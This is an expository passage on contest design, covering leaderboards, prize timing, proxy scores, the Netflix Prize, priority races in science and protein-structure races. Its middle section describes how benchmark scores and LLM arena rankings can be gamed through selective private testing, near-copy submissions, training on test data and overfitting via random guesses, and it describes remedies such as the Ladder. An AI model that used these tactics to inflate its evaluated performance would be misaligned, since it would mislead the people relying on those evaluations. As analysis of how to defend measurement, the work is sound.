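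The trial's result is in the direction the model predicts, but students without a leaderboard in the trial got no feedback at all, whereas teams without one in the model still see their own scores. Those students therefore had little reason to submit twice. The large gap in submissions may be due more to students seeing their own scores than to seeing their rivals'.

### Evidence from the laboratory

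Hudja and colleagues ran the cleaner comparison, in which everyone saw their own scores but only some could also see the leading score. In each of ten rounds, students at Purdue University could pay a dollar to draw a random number, and whoever had the highest number at the end won the prize. The table gives the total number of draws per contest.

| Contest | Predicted, own score only | Predicted, leaderboard | Observed, own score only | Observed, leaderboard |
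|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, $10 prize | 8.36 | 6.34 | 8.50 | 7.54 |
| Four players, $30 prize | 26.17 | 21.40 | 18.83 | 14.93 |

The leaderboard reduced the number of draws in both versions. With two players, the theory also predicted that the leaderboard would lower the winning number from 23.4 to 21.8, and the observed winning number was lower. As predicted, leaders drew less often than the players behind them, and everyone drew less as the leading number rose.

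Two differences from Kaggle's contests probably explain the opposite result. A player had at most ten attempts, while the better Kaggle teams made 40 submissions on average. All players also had the same chance of a good draw. On Kaggle, part of the estimated gain comes from keeping strong teams in the contest, which cannot happen when everyone is equally able. A draw cost 10 per cent of the prize with two players and 3 per cent with four, compared with about 2 per cent at most in the estimates for Kaggle. By Lemus and Marshall's pattern, the higher cost should have favoured the leaderboard, so the short deadline seems to have outweighed it.

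A leaderboard will probably help if the hospital gives teams three months and lets them submit every day, since its contest will then look more like Kaggle's. If it holds a weekend event where each team can test a few ideas, it may do better to show each team only its own score.

Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, model a two-stage all-pay auction between two people in which a dollar spent early counts the same as a dollar spent late. They find that the type of feedback given between the stages does not affect average total spending, which equals the value of the prize.

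In one experiment, 180 students at NYU Abu Dhabi competed in pairs for a prize of 20 dirhams under four feedback rules. Between the stages, they learned either their rival's exact spending, only who was ahead, only whether the rival had spent at least 5 dirhams, or only whether the rival had spent at least 10. Pairs spent 7 to 9 per cent more than the prize was worth under every rule, and the differences between the rules were not statistically significant. Students who had already spent more were less likely to drop out, although money already spent should not have mattered. All four rules gave some feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether students would have spent more with none.

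### When a solution may not exist

A team that sees rivals' accuracy scores rising knows that progress is possible. In the search for a proof or a cure, there may be no partial results to rank, and hearing nothing from rivals suggests that the problem may not be solvable. Halac, Kartik and Liu analysed contests of this kind in 2017. Economists call the work in them experimentation, because each failed attempt teaches the team about whether the problem can be solved. The sponsor has to decide when to announce a success and how to divide the prize.

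Suppose a problem has an even chance of being solvable, and that if it is, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. Two teams have time for two attempts each, at 9,000 dollars an attempt, and the prize is 100,000 dollars. In an ordinary contest, the sponsor announces a success at once and pays the whole prize for it. If the sponsor announces nothing after the first round, each team knows that both attempts failed, and the chance that the problem can be solved falls from 50 to 14 per cent. Even if its rival dropped out, a team would expect only 8,300 dollars from another attempt, less than the attempt costs, so both quit. The sponsor gets a solution 42 per cent of the time.

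If the sponsor instead announces nothing until the end and splits the prize equally between all the teams that have succeeded by then, a team whose first attempt failed knows only about its own failure. It puts the chance that the problem can be solved at 29 per cent. Another attempt is worth about 9,900 dollars to it, even though it may have to share the prize, so it tries again. The sponsor gets a solution 49 per cent of the time for the same prize money.

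Neither hiding successes nor sharing the prize works alone. If the sponsor hides successes but pays only the first team to succeed, a second attempt is worth at most 6,900 dollars, because the rival may already have won. If it shares the prize but announces successes, the lack of an announcement discourages teams as much as before. Halac, Kartik and Liu show more generally that announcing a success immediately is best with a winner-take-all prize, but that hiding successes and sharing the prize can together produce more innovation. The drawback is that a team may keep looking for a solution its rival already has.

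Deck and Kimbrough tested this kind of contest in the laboratory in 2017 and, according to Hudja and colleagues, found that withholding information led to better results.

### Prizes before the end

A sponsor who keeps the leaderboard can try to limit the discouragement by changing when it pays. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, distinguish two reasons a team might not make another attempt. The top score may already be too high to beat, which matters most near the end. Early on, the larger worry is that rivals have plenty of time to overtake any lead. Contingent prizes, which depend on what happens during the contest, can reduce this worry.

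For example, suppose each attempt costs a team 5,000 dollars and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a result good enough to lead at halfway and a 4 per cent chance of producing one good enough to win at the end. If the hospital pays the whole 100,000 dollars at the end, an attempt is worth 4,000 dollars on average, so the team makes none. If the hospital instead pays 30,000 dollars to the leader at halfway and 70,000 dollars to the winner at the end, an attempt in the first half is worth 6,000 plus 2,800 dollars, so the team makes one.

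The same split can reduce effort if an attempt costs 3,000 dollars. With a single final prize, the team would try in the first half and, if that failed, again in the second. With the split, an attempt in the second half is worth only 2,800 dollars, so the team tries only once.

Lemus and Marshall estimated the balance with a model of the ten best teams in each of the same 57 Kaggle contests. They simulated six alternatives to a single final prize, first choosing the best version for each contest and then using one version for all of them. The table shows the average change in the number of submissions.

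| Prize design | Best version for each contest | One version for all contests |
|---|---|---|
| Two prizes for the leader, at halfway and the end | +13% | +13% |
| Four prizes for the leader, at equal intervals | +25% | +25% |
| Six prizes for the leader, at equal intervals | +31% | +30% |
| Two prizes for the leader, one at a chosen date and one at the end | +21% | +15% |
| Whole prize to the first team to pass a set score | +31% | −85% |
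| One prize for passing a set score first, one for the final leader | +37% | +8% |

Prizes for reaching a set score work well only if the sponsor knows how difficult the problem is, because a target that suits one contest can be trivial or impossible in another. Prizes at fixed dates work much better when the sponsor knows little, because the leader on that date wins regardless of score. The best scores rose by much less than the number of submissions, by at most 0.047 standard deviations on average. Lemus and Marshall also found that the best of these designs could match the results of a single final prize with about half the money, saving nearly 15,000 dollars per contest.

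The model assumes that the ten teams are equally able and that only the leader is paid. It also assumes that a team just behind the leader is as likely to take the lead as one far behind, and that the prize design does not affect who enters. A real interim prize might have different effects if one strong team is likely to win every instalment.

Lemus and Marshall therefore tested two of the designs on 405 students in 81 groups, with a single final prize for comparison. In one design, the leader two days before the end of an 11-day contest won 30 per cent of the money. In the other, that share went to the first student to pass a set score, and the final leader won the rest. The design with the set score improved results by more than the model had predicted. In an earlier two-stage laboratory contest, however, Klein and Schmutzler found that a single final prize raised effort by 41 per cent,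 so paying part of the money early is not always better.

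## When the score measures only part of what the sponsor wants

The hospital ranks entries by their accuracy on hidden records, but it also wants a model that keeps working as its patients change and that its own staff can maintain. Accuracy is a proxy score, a measurable quantity that the sponsor uses to rank entries in place of the quality it wants. A public ranking can make teams work harder, but the extra work may go only into what the score measures.

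### Measured and unmeasured work

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, of which the employer can measure only some. In the hospital's case, a team can spend its days on tuning, which raises accuracy on the test, or on reliability, which the test does not measure. The team has its own reasons to do some reliability work, such as its reputation. Write b for what a day of tuning earns, m for what a day of reliability work is worth to the team itself, and k for how strongly the two compete for time. If each further day of either activity costs 100 dollars more than the last, and each day of one adds k × 100 dollars to the daily cost of the other, the team chooses (with b and m in hundreds of dollars)

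days of tuning = (b − k·m)/(1 − k²)

days of reliability work = (m − k·b)/(1 − k²)

When k is positive, a higher b increases tuning and reduces reliability work. When k is zero, reliability work stays the same. When k is negative, tuning teaches the team something useful for reliability, so a higher b increases both.

Suppose k is 0.5 and a day of reliability work is worth 1,200 dollars to the team and another 1,200 to the hospital. The hospital values a day of tuning at 1,800 dollars. The last column of the table shows the total value of the work to the hospital and the team, minus its cost.

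| Earnings per day of tuning | Days of tuning | Days of reliability work | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 0 | 12 | $21,600 |
| $1,200 | 8 | 8 | $24,000 |
| $1,800 | 16 | 4 | $21,600 |
| $2,400 | 24 | 0 | $14,400 |

The best rate is the value of a day of tuning minus k times the value of a day of reliability work, or 1,800 − 600 = 1,200 dollars. If the hospital valued reliability work at 2,400 dollars a day or more, it should pay nothing for accuracy, even though accuracy is valuable and easy to measure.

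The argument depends on the team's motives. A team that cares only about money does no reliability work however much it is paid for accuracy, so paying it well for accuracy does not reduce that work.

### What rivalry adds

An employer can pay a low rate for the measured task. In a contest, the rate depends on the size of the prize and on how close the teams are. In the earlier Lazear–Rosen example, an extra point of accuracy was worth about 14,100 dollars to each team. If a day of tuning adds a tenth of a point, that day is worth about 1,410 dollars, and each team spends about 11 days on tuning and 7 on reliability work.

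If the hospital uses a larger test set that halves the role of luck, a day of tuning is worth 2,820 dollars. The teams then tune for 28 days and do no reliability work, so the hospital measures accuracy more precisely but gets a less reliable model.

Kaggle offers some evidence on how contestants divide their effort. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, distinguish creative effort, such as designing a new method, from mechanistic effort, such as trying many settings by brute force. They had a language model list the techniques of each kind in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle contests held before ChatGPT, and checked the results against human readers and other language models. More able contestants used roughly 50 per cent more creative techniques than the others but about the same number of mechanistic ones, and scored about 4 per cent higher. A count of techniques is a rough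 measure of effort, because a new idea can take anywhere from an afternoon to a month.

In their model, competition leads weaker contestants, but not the most able, to do more mechanistic work than they would alone. Steeper prizes make everyone put in more creative effort, which seems to contradict Holmström and Milgrom. The difference is that both kinds of effort raise the score in this model, so a larger prize rewards creative work too. Steeper prizes would not help the hospital get reliability, because reliability does not affect the score. Qiu and colleagues also predict that once AI makes mechanistic work productive enough, contestants will stop doing creative work and scores will no longer show who is able, but their data are too old to test this.

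### The Netflix Prize

Netflix's million-dollar prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, had an exact target. Customers rated films from one to five stars, and contestants predicted ratings that Netflix kept hidden. Accuracy was measured by root mean squared error, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9525 stars on the final test. The first team to cut the error by 10 per cent, to 0.8572, would start a 30-day countdown, after which the best entry would win.

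In the first year, a team reached an improvement of 8.43 per cent by combining 107 algorithms and won an interim prize of 50,000 dollars. The remaining 1.6 percentage points took nearly two more years. Teams found that averaging many different models reduced the error, so rivals merged and pooled their predictions. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which combined three earlier teams and several hundred models, and a rival alliance called The Ensemble both reached 10.06 per cent. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it submitted 20 minutes earlier.

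Netflix never put the winning entry into service. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of building it into their system. By then Netflix had also moved from posting DVDs to streaming, so it could see what people watched and relied less on their ratings. It did use two of the 107 algorithms from the first year, after adapting them to handle more than five billion ratings instead of 100 million. Those two alone had an error of about 0.88, so they achieved most of the first year's improvement.

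Entries were scored precisely on error but not on the cost of running the model, so a team gained by adding another model whenever it lowered the error at all. Netflix did get two useful algorithms and a great deal of publicity, so the prize may still have been a good bargain. But the last two years of competition mostly produced accuracy that the company did not want enough to use.

### The best of many noisy scores

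Even when accuracy is all the sponsor wants, the winning score usually overstates the winner's accuracy. Suppose ten entries would all be right about 85 per cent of patients in the long run, and the hospital tests them on 1,000 patients. Each measured score then has a standard deviation of about 1.13 percentage points. The best of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 86.7 per cent even though it is no better than the rest.

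The inflation is smaller if the entries make the same mistakes on the same patients, or if one entry really is much better than the others. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds the same problem in public rankings of language models, where halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many test tasks. It proposes correcting each score for its position in the ranking and grouping models into tiers when the data cannot separate them. On this view, a developer who claims to have the best model should lead by more than the expected inflation.

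Teams that submit repeatedly can also learn about the hidden answers from their scores. Suppose half of the hospital's test patients returned within a month, and the public leaderboard uses 4,000 of the test patients. A team could submit 800 sets of random guesses, keep those that score above 50 per cent, and then use the most common guess for each patient among the sets it kept. These predictions would score about 60 per cent on the public leaderboard but 50 per cent on other patients. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the predictions fit those 4,000 patients instead of patients in general.

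In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder to limit what teams can learn about the test data from repeated submissions. The Ladder shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If a team's displayed score is 50 per cent and the margin is three points, fewer than one random guess in 10,000 would change it, so guessing reveals almost nothing. Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed scores stay close to the true ones even after a very large number of submissions. With that margin, however, a team that makes a real gain of two points gets no feedback.

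Ordinary leaderboards have been more reliable than the random-guess example suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In contests scored by accuracy, the two sets of scores agreed closely. The gaps were somewhat larger among the top 10 per cent of submissions, but still typically less than one percentage point. The three clear exceptions had unusual test data. One did not split its public and final data properly at random, another had only 90 public test cases, and the third drew its test data from only seven people.

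This is good evidence that ordinary work on a model does little harm to a large test set. It is weaker evidence about deliberate gaming, because Kaggle awards prizes based on the final data, so a team gains nothing by overfitting the public part. It also does not cover language models, whose developers choose their own training data and may gain customers from a high public ranking.

### Rankings of language models

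Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million head-to-head comparisons from LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest-scoring one would have scored about two standard deviations above its true level. In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is genuine.

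Private tests also gave companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 30 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The experiment shows how much a company could gain on the Arena's kind of question, but not that any company trained its models this way or that such training makes a model worse at other things.

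Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the Arena, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis, and the Arena's operators argued that all developers were free to submit more models.

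A developer can also gain by openly submitting near-copies of a model. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and the developer benefits from the luckiest. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the lottery-ticket effect in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. Luck matters because the top models are close. At the time of the study, the first-ranked model won only 58 per cent of its comparisons with the twentieth. Singh and colleagues had submitted identical copies of a model and found one ranked several places above the other, although the margins of error overlapped.

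Hays and colleagues propose asking developers to rank their own models. If a developer's ranking conflicts with the votes, all the models involved in the conflict get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies and ranks A above B. If A scores 1,210 and B scores 1,190, A keeps its 1,210. If A scores 1,190 and B scores 1,210, both get 1,190, which is A's own score. Either way, the developer does no better than with A alone. In simulations based on the Arena's data, the rule also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers misranked some of their own models.

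Adding copies of a model can do more than give extra chances at a lucky score. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of whichever model helped most moved one model from 19th place to 4th, though gains of one to seven places were more common. In the theoretical model by Hays and colleagues, a new competitor hardly affects the others' scores if all voters share the same preferences, so the larger shifts may mean that real voters' preferences differ.

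On a benchmark that combines many tasks, a developer can train its model on some of the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would need to train on to reach first place. On a suite of 24 difficult tasks with 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks if the ranking used the average score and 22 if it used the share of rivals beaten on each task. On a second suite, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the corresponding numbers were 16 and 44.5.

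Averages are easier to rig because a huge gain on one weak task can make up for small deficits on many others. A model that trails by an average of two points over 24 tasks is 48 points behind in total, so it could catch up by improving from 76 to 100 per cent on two tasks. Under the other rule, the most a model can gain on a task is to beat the rivals that were ahead of it there. The calculation assumes that training on one task does not affect the others. It also covers models of every rank, and a model near the top needs fewer tasks than the typical one.

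Win rates also have drawbacks. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) shows that a model ranked sixth on every dataset can come first overall, while a model that is first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest can miss the top ten. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, show that win rates encourage developers to build similar models. When users choose imperfectly, a small improvement wins the most extra votes on tasks where two models are about equally good, so developers do best to work on those tasks. Users may gain more from a model that is outstanding at something. Donahue and Raghavan would multiply each model's chance of being chosen by the value of its answer, which users could rate from one to ten.

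### Tuning races and the weight of each question

A developer can raise its score without training on the test data by training on similar questions in the same format. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses a contest in which each developer has a model of some underlying quality and can pay for such benchmark-specific tuning. Rewards depend on rank alone. Suppose a weaker developer can overtake a stronger one with a little tuning. The stronger one responds with a little more, and this continues until one of them finds further tuning too expensive and stops. The other can then cut back, which makes it worthwhile for the first to start again.

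Chen and colleagues show that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium in which every developer chooses a fixed amount of tuning. Where such an equilibrium exists, the ranking is correct. They do not consider developers who choose the amount at random, as contestants do in the equilibrium of the all-pay auction. If developers did so, a weaker one would sometimes rank first.

The proposed remedy is for the organiser to tune every model on the same data before testing it. The first steps of tuning raise the score most, so a developer that adds more afterwards gains little. In a case study on one benchmark, after the organiser had tuned the models for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The study used Qwen models of very different sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, whereas leading models are usually much closer in quality.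 The organiser also needs to be able to train each model, which companies that keep their models private may not allow.

Benchmark designers can also change how much each question counts. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to this choice. For a single test item, the best weight is

weight = w·x/(x + r·s)

Here w is the value to society of an improvement on the item, x is how easily a laboratory can achieve one, s is the random variation in the score, and r is how much the laboratory dislikes risk. If w is 1 and r·s is 1, an item with x = 4 should get a weight of 0.8, and an item with x = 1 should get 0.5. With many items, the formula also accounts for how training for one can help or harm performance on others.

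Haupt and colleagues estimated the value of common test items from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. Mathematics items compared poorly because other items were better on some criteria and no worse on the rest. Training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve about half of the items, while training on more general text was cheapest for only 14 per cent. Scoring by a plain average of the items therefore encourages laboratories to work on those that improve with training on example answers. These results come from small models and from one view of what society values.

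The designer's choice of weights has less effect when laboratories compete for rank. Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the designer can shift effort between items but cannot reduce the overall pressure to raise the score. Companies also have reason to influence the weights. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) shows in a simple model that a company gains more from steering a benchmark towards its own strengths when the rewards for a high score are larger.

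### What a sponsor can do about it

A hidden final test removes the gain from overfitting the public leaderboard and requires little beyond some extra data. The winning score is still inflated, because the sponsor picks the best of many noisy results. If the hospital needs to know how good its new model is, it should test the model again on patients whose data were not used to choose it.

Limits on submissions reduce what teams can learn about the public test. With 100 submissions instead of 800, the random-guess trick would score about 54 per cent instead of 60. But limits also give teams less feedback, and teams can evade them by registering several accounts. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena allow each company perhaps three private versions at a time and publish every score permanently. Publishing every score does more to prevent selective reporting, since a company with three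 hidden scores can still choose the luckiest.

The hospital can also require working code, then run each finalist's model on its own computers, look for leaked answers, and measure running costs. This lets it measure some of the previously unmeasured work, which helps with problems the sponsor thought of in advance. But it also makes more work for the sponsor and drives away teams that will not reveal their methods. Requiring teams to hand over their methods also does not make them choose simple ones.

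Netflix could have avoided the close finish over hundredths of a percentage point by treating near-equal scores as ties. If the hospital counts every entry within one point of the best as tied and gives the prize to the one that is cheapest to run, a team close to the top gains more from simplifying its model than from another tenth of a point. Teams near the one-point cutoff still have a strong reason to tune their models for a higher score.

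A sponsor can pay for the second activity directly by offering separate prizes for methods. In the earlier example, suppose the hospital pays the full 1,800 dollars per day of tuning and 1,200 dollars per day of reliability work. The team then does 8 days of tuning and 20 of reliability work, and the net value is 31,200 dollars, compared with at most 24,000 if the hospital pays for accuracy alone. But somebody has to judge the reliability work, and a careless judge would add noise or reward good writing instead of reliability.

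Some organisers offer recognition instead of money for this part. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a Kaggle contest, divides its 40,000 dollars according to the final hidden scores. Top teams can become co-authors of the article on the results if they describe their methods well enough, and the organisers invite them to a live trial in four buildings. Netflix also required the winners of its interim prizes to publish a description of their method. Both algorithms that Netflix put into service came from the first of those winners.

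## The priority rule in science and the race to be first

Scientists compete to make discoveries even though most discoveries carry no announced prize. They do so because of the priority rule, the custom that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. Credit brings citations, jobs, grants and honours. It comes from other scientists, universities and funders, but none of them sets the rules, so the contest has no sponsor.

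### Why the first to publish gets the credit

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought over who invented calculus. Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier fought over who discovered HIV, so bitterly that two governments had to settle the matter. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that such quarrels come from the way science works and have little to do with vanity. Scientists are expected to produce original work and are rewarded mostly with recognition, so a scientist who loses the credit loses the main reward. In a 1974 survey cited in Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), nearly two-thirds of scientists said that a rival had beaten them to a result, or "scooped" them, at least once.

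*Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) explains the economic benefit of rewarding priority, which is that anyone can check the date on a paper, while a scientist's effort is hard to observe. A reward for coming second would be harder to administer, because a judge would have to decide whether the second scientist made the discovery independently or copied it.

The rule also encourages scientists to share what they find. Once a result is public, anyone can use it for free, so a discoverer might prefer to keep it secret, but under the priority rule a secret result earns no credit. Stephan and Levin (1996) wrote that scientists' interest in priority goes a long way towards solving this problem because it encourages them to share quickly. The rule works this way only if scientists have to explain a result to claim it. In 1676 Robert Hooke established the date of his claim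 to the law of springs by publishing it as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later.

Scientists still have reasons to keep quiet before they finish. Reporting a failed approach earns little credit, so rivals may repeat it. Publishing a partial result secures some credit but gives rivals a better starting point. According to *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), Boyer found in a 2014 model that the risk of losing the larger race can lead scientists to publish intermediate results. However, some scientists may then drop out after the easy stages, even though they would have stayed to the end if only the complete solution had been publishable.

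### Dividing scientists between two programmes

Philosophers of science have defended the priority rule for other reasons. In 1990 Philip Kitcher pointed out that scientists who care only about finding the truth might all join the most promising programme, while scientists who want credit have a reason to spread out. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that it makes sense to reward only the first discovery, because society gains little from a repeat.

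Suppose six scientists choose between programmes A and B, which would lead to different but equally important discoveries. Each scientist on A succeeds with probability 0.5 and each scientist on B with probability 0.2. The scientists succeed independently, unlike the hospital's two teams on the same method, which succeeded or failed together. Whoever makes a discovery first gets 100 points of credit. Scientists on the same programme are equally likely to be first, so each expects an equal share of the programme's credit.

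| Scientists on A and B | Points expected by each on A | Points expected by each on B | Expected discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 16.4 | – | 0.98 |
| 5 and 1 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 1.17 |
| 4 and 2 | 23.4 | 18.0 | 1.30 |
| 3 and 3 | 29.2 | 16.3 | 1.36 |
| 2 and 4 | 37.5 | 14.8 | 1.34 |

If all six scientists work on programme A, each expects 16.4 points, while one who moves to B expects 20. One therefore moves, which raises expected discoveries from 0.98 to 1.17. No one follows, because a second scientist on B would expect only 18 points and those on A now expect 19.4. Expected discoveries would be highest with three scientists on each programme. The fifth scientist on A expects 19.4 points but raises the programme's chance of success by only 3 percentage points. Most of that credit would otherwise have gone to the other four, who would probably have made the discovery anyway.

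Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, showed that if credit matches a project's importance and is shared equally among those who succeed, scientists usually choose projects in a way that is not best for science. Two familiar kinds of unfairness can fix this, either giving some projects more credit than their importance warrants or giving some scientists more credit than their contributions warrant.

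One remedy is to give some questions more credit than they deserve. If a discovery on B brought 150 points, although it is no more important than one on A, three scientists would choose each programme. But if it brought 300 points, five of the six would choose B and expected discoveries would fall back to 1.17.

The other is to give some people more than their share. Suppose that when several scientists make the same discovery, the most famous of them gets all the credit, an extreme form of what Merton called the Matthew effect. The most famous scientist expects 50 points from A and chooses it. The second expects 25 from A, because the first fails half of the time, and 20 from B, so she also chooses A. The third expects 12.5 from A and 20 from B, and chooses B. The fourth and fifth also choose B, and the sixth returns to A. Each scientist's expected credit now equals what he or she adds to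 the chance of a discovery, so three end up on each programme. But the sixth scientist expects a quarter of what the first does for the same work, and might leave science. The model assumes a fixed six scientists, so it leaves out that loss.

### When to publish

A scientist in a race also has to decide when the work is good enough to publish. In a 2017 model by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, an idea improves the longer its owner develops it, but a rival may publish first and take all the credit. Hill and Stein extended this model by giving the loser some credit and letting scientists decide how much to invest in getting a project started.

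Two scientists work in secret on the same problem. Neither knows whether the other has managed to start, or when. Write Q(m) for the quality of the work after m years, r for the yearly rate at which scientists discount later credit, g for the chance that the rival has started, and s for the loser's credit as a share of the winner's. The rival is equally likely to have started at any time up to Δ years before or after. When both scientists behave alike, each publishes at the point where

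Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(1 − s)/(Δ·[2 − g(1 − s)])

The left side is the rate at which more work improves the result. The right side is the rate at which waiting reduces the credit a scientist can expect, through delay and the risk of losing the race. The importance of the problem cancels out because it multiplies the credit in every case. It affects timing only indirectly, because scientists invest more in starting on important problems, so g is higher there and they publish sooner.

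For example, let quality be m/(m + 1) of the best possible, let r be 10 per cent and let Δ be one year:

| Chance that a rival has started | Time and quality if the loser gets nothing | Time and quality if the loser gets 80% of the winner's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 years, 73% | 2.7 years, 73% |
| 50% | 1.1 years, 52% | 2.1 years, 68% |
| 90% | 0.7 years, 40% | 1.8 years, 64% |

So the amount of haste depends heavily on what second place is worth.

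### Evidence from protein structures

To test this, Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where quality can be measured objectively. Biologists work out a protein's shape by crystallizing the protein, passing X-rays through the crystal and fitting a model to the pattern the X-rays make. More time can improve both the crystal and the fit. Biologists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive whose software measures how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside, and how many of the model's bond angles are implausible. Hill and Stein combined these three measures into one index of quality.

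They studied the first structure deposited for each of 20,434 proteins. They estimated a protein's potential by using facts that biologists knew beforehand, such as its organism and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They counted a race whenever one team's structure became public after another team had deposited the same one.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential, using the 16,215 structures that university and company scientists deposited. The high-potential proteins were in a race about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the low-potential ones. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure, but they were about two and a half months faster for the high-potential proteins. The quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations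 lower.

The gap in quality might arise because important proteins are harder to solve, but controlling for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Comparing different projects by the same laboratory head reduced the gap to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

Hill and Stein's best check uses the other 4,219 structures, which came from structural-genomics groups. Governments fund these groups to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and their scientists have less to gain from being first. Only 19 per cent of their structures led to a published paper, compared with 83 per cent for the rest. Their structures were about as good as other scientists' for unimportant proteins, but clearly better for important ones. If difficulty affects both equally, competition accounts for the remaining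 difference, which is about 0.4 standard deviations of quality and four months of work.

The most direct comparison gives less support, since structures that were actually in a race were no worse than the others, within the margin of error. Hill and Stein attribute this to scientists responding to the races they fear, while the data record only the few that happened. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the case rests mainly on the genomics comparison.

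They also tested the mechanism directly with a survey experiment, which asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Some were told that a rival was almost certainly working on it, and others that almost certainly nobody was. The first group said they would finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group's score for planned checks, such as repeating the main experiment, was only 3.4 per cent lower. Answers from 8,237 researchers in several fields mostly pointed the same way. However, fewer than one in ten people contacted replied, and respondents could say they would work carefully without having to do it.

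Rushing research does the most harm when others can't build on the result. Hill and Stein give the example of an ornithologist who surveys the egg proteins of 350 bird species instead of 700. Someone else can survey the other 350 without repeating any work. But suppose a biologist spends six months on a low-resolution protein structure when a year would have produced a high-resolution one. The next team needs a new crystal and a full year, so the two teams spend 18 months on what one could have done in 12.

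Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the lost quality. Assuming a structure costs roughly 120,000 dollars, Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments have cost between 2.3 and 6.6 billion dollars since 1971. Allowing for uncertainty in the cost per structure widens the range to between 1.5 and 8.8 billion. These estimates leave out any benefit of having a rough structure months earlier, which could be large during an epidemic.

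### What a scooped team loses

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the same archive to measure the effects of losing a race. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that they analysed more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. The losing team's work received 21 per cent fewer citations, and was almost 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and 24 per cent less likely to become highly cited. In a 2023 version of the paper, Hill and Stein found that losing teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, and concluded that these races are not winner-take-all.

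If the loser gets 21 per cent fewer citations, the winner gets about 56 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. That is close to the split in the right-hand column of the earlier table, where competition shortens the work much less.

Scientists seem to overestimate the harm of losing a race, and Kellogg Insight describes their fears as exaggerated. In the model, how much scientists rush depends on the loss they expect, so publicising the real figure might slow them down.

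The figure covers only teams that had already deposited a structure when their rival's became public. These teams had nearly finished, so they could still publish. A team that learns of a rival's success during the first year of its own project may give up, and these data would not include its loss. Citations are also only part of the credit. The second team to discover something important may be cited nearly as often as the first and still never win a Nobel Prize.

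### Patent races

Economists modelled races for patents before they modelled races to publish. In a 1979 model by Glenn Loury, each firm's spending on research sets the rate at which it is likely to make a breakthrough, and the first firm to make one gets the whole reward. Past spending does not bring the breakthrough any closer, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them keep going. If the rate is proportional to spending, a firm's chance of being first equals its share of total spending, as in Tullock's raffle. When a firm spends more, part of its gain comes from lowering its rivals' chances of winning. The firms together therefore spend too much if the patent is worth as much to the winner as the invention is to society.

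The model does not account for quality, since an invention in it either exists or does not. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review new research, notes a long-standing worry that rewarding the first to file a patent leads inventors to refine their inventions less. It also notes that this effect has been hard to measure.

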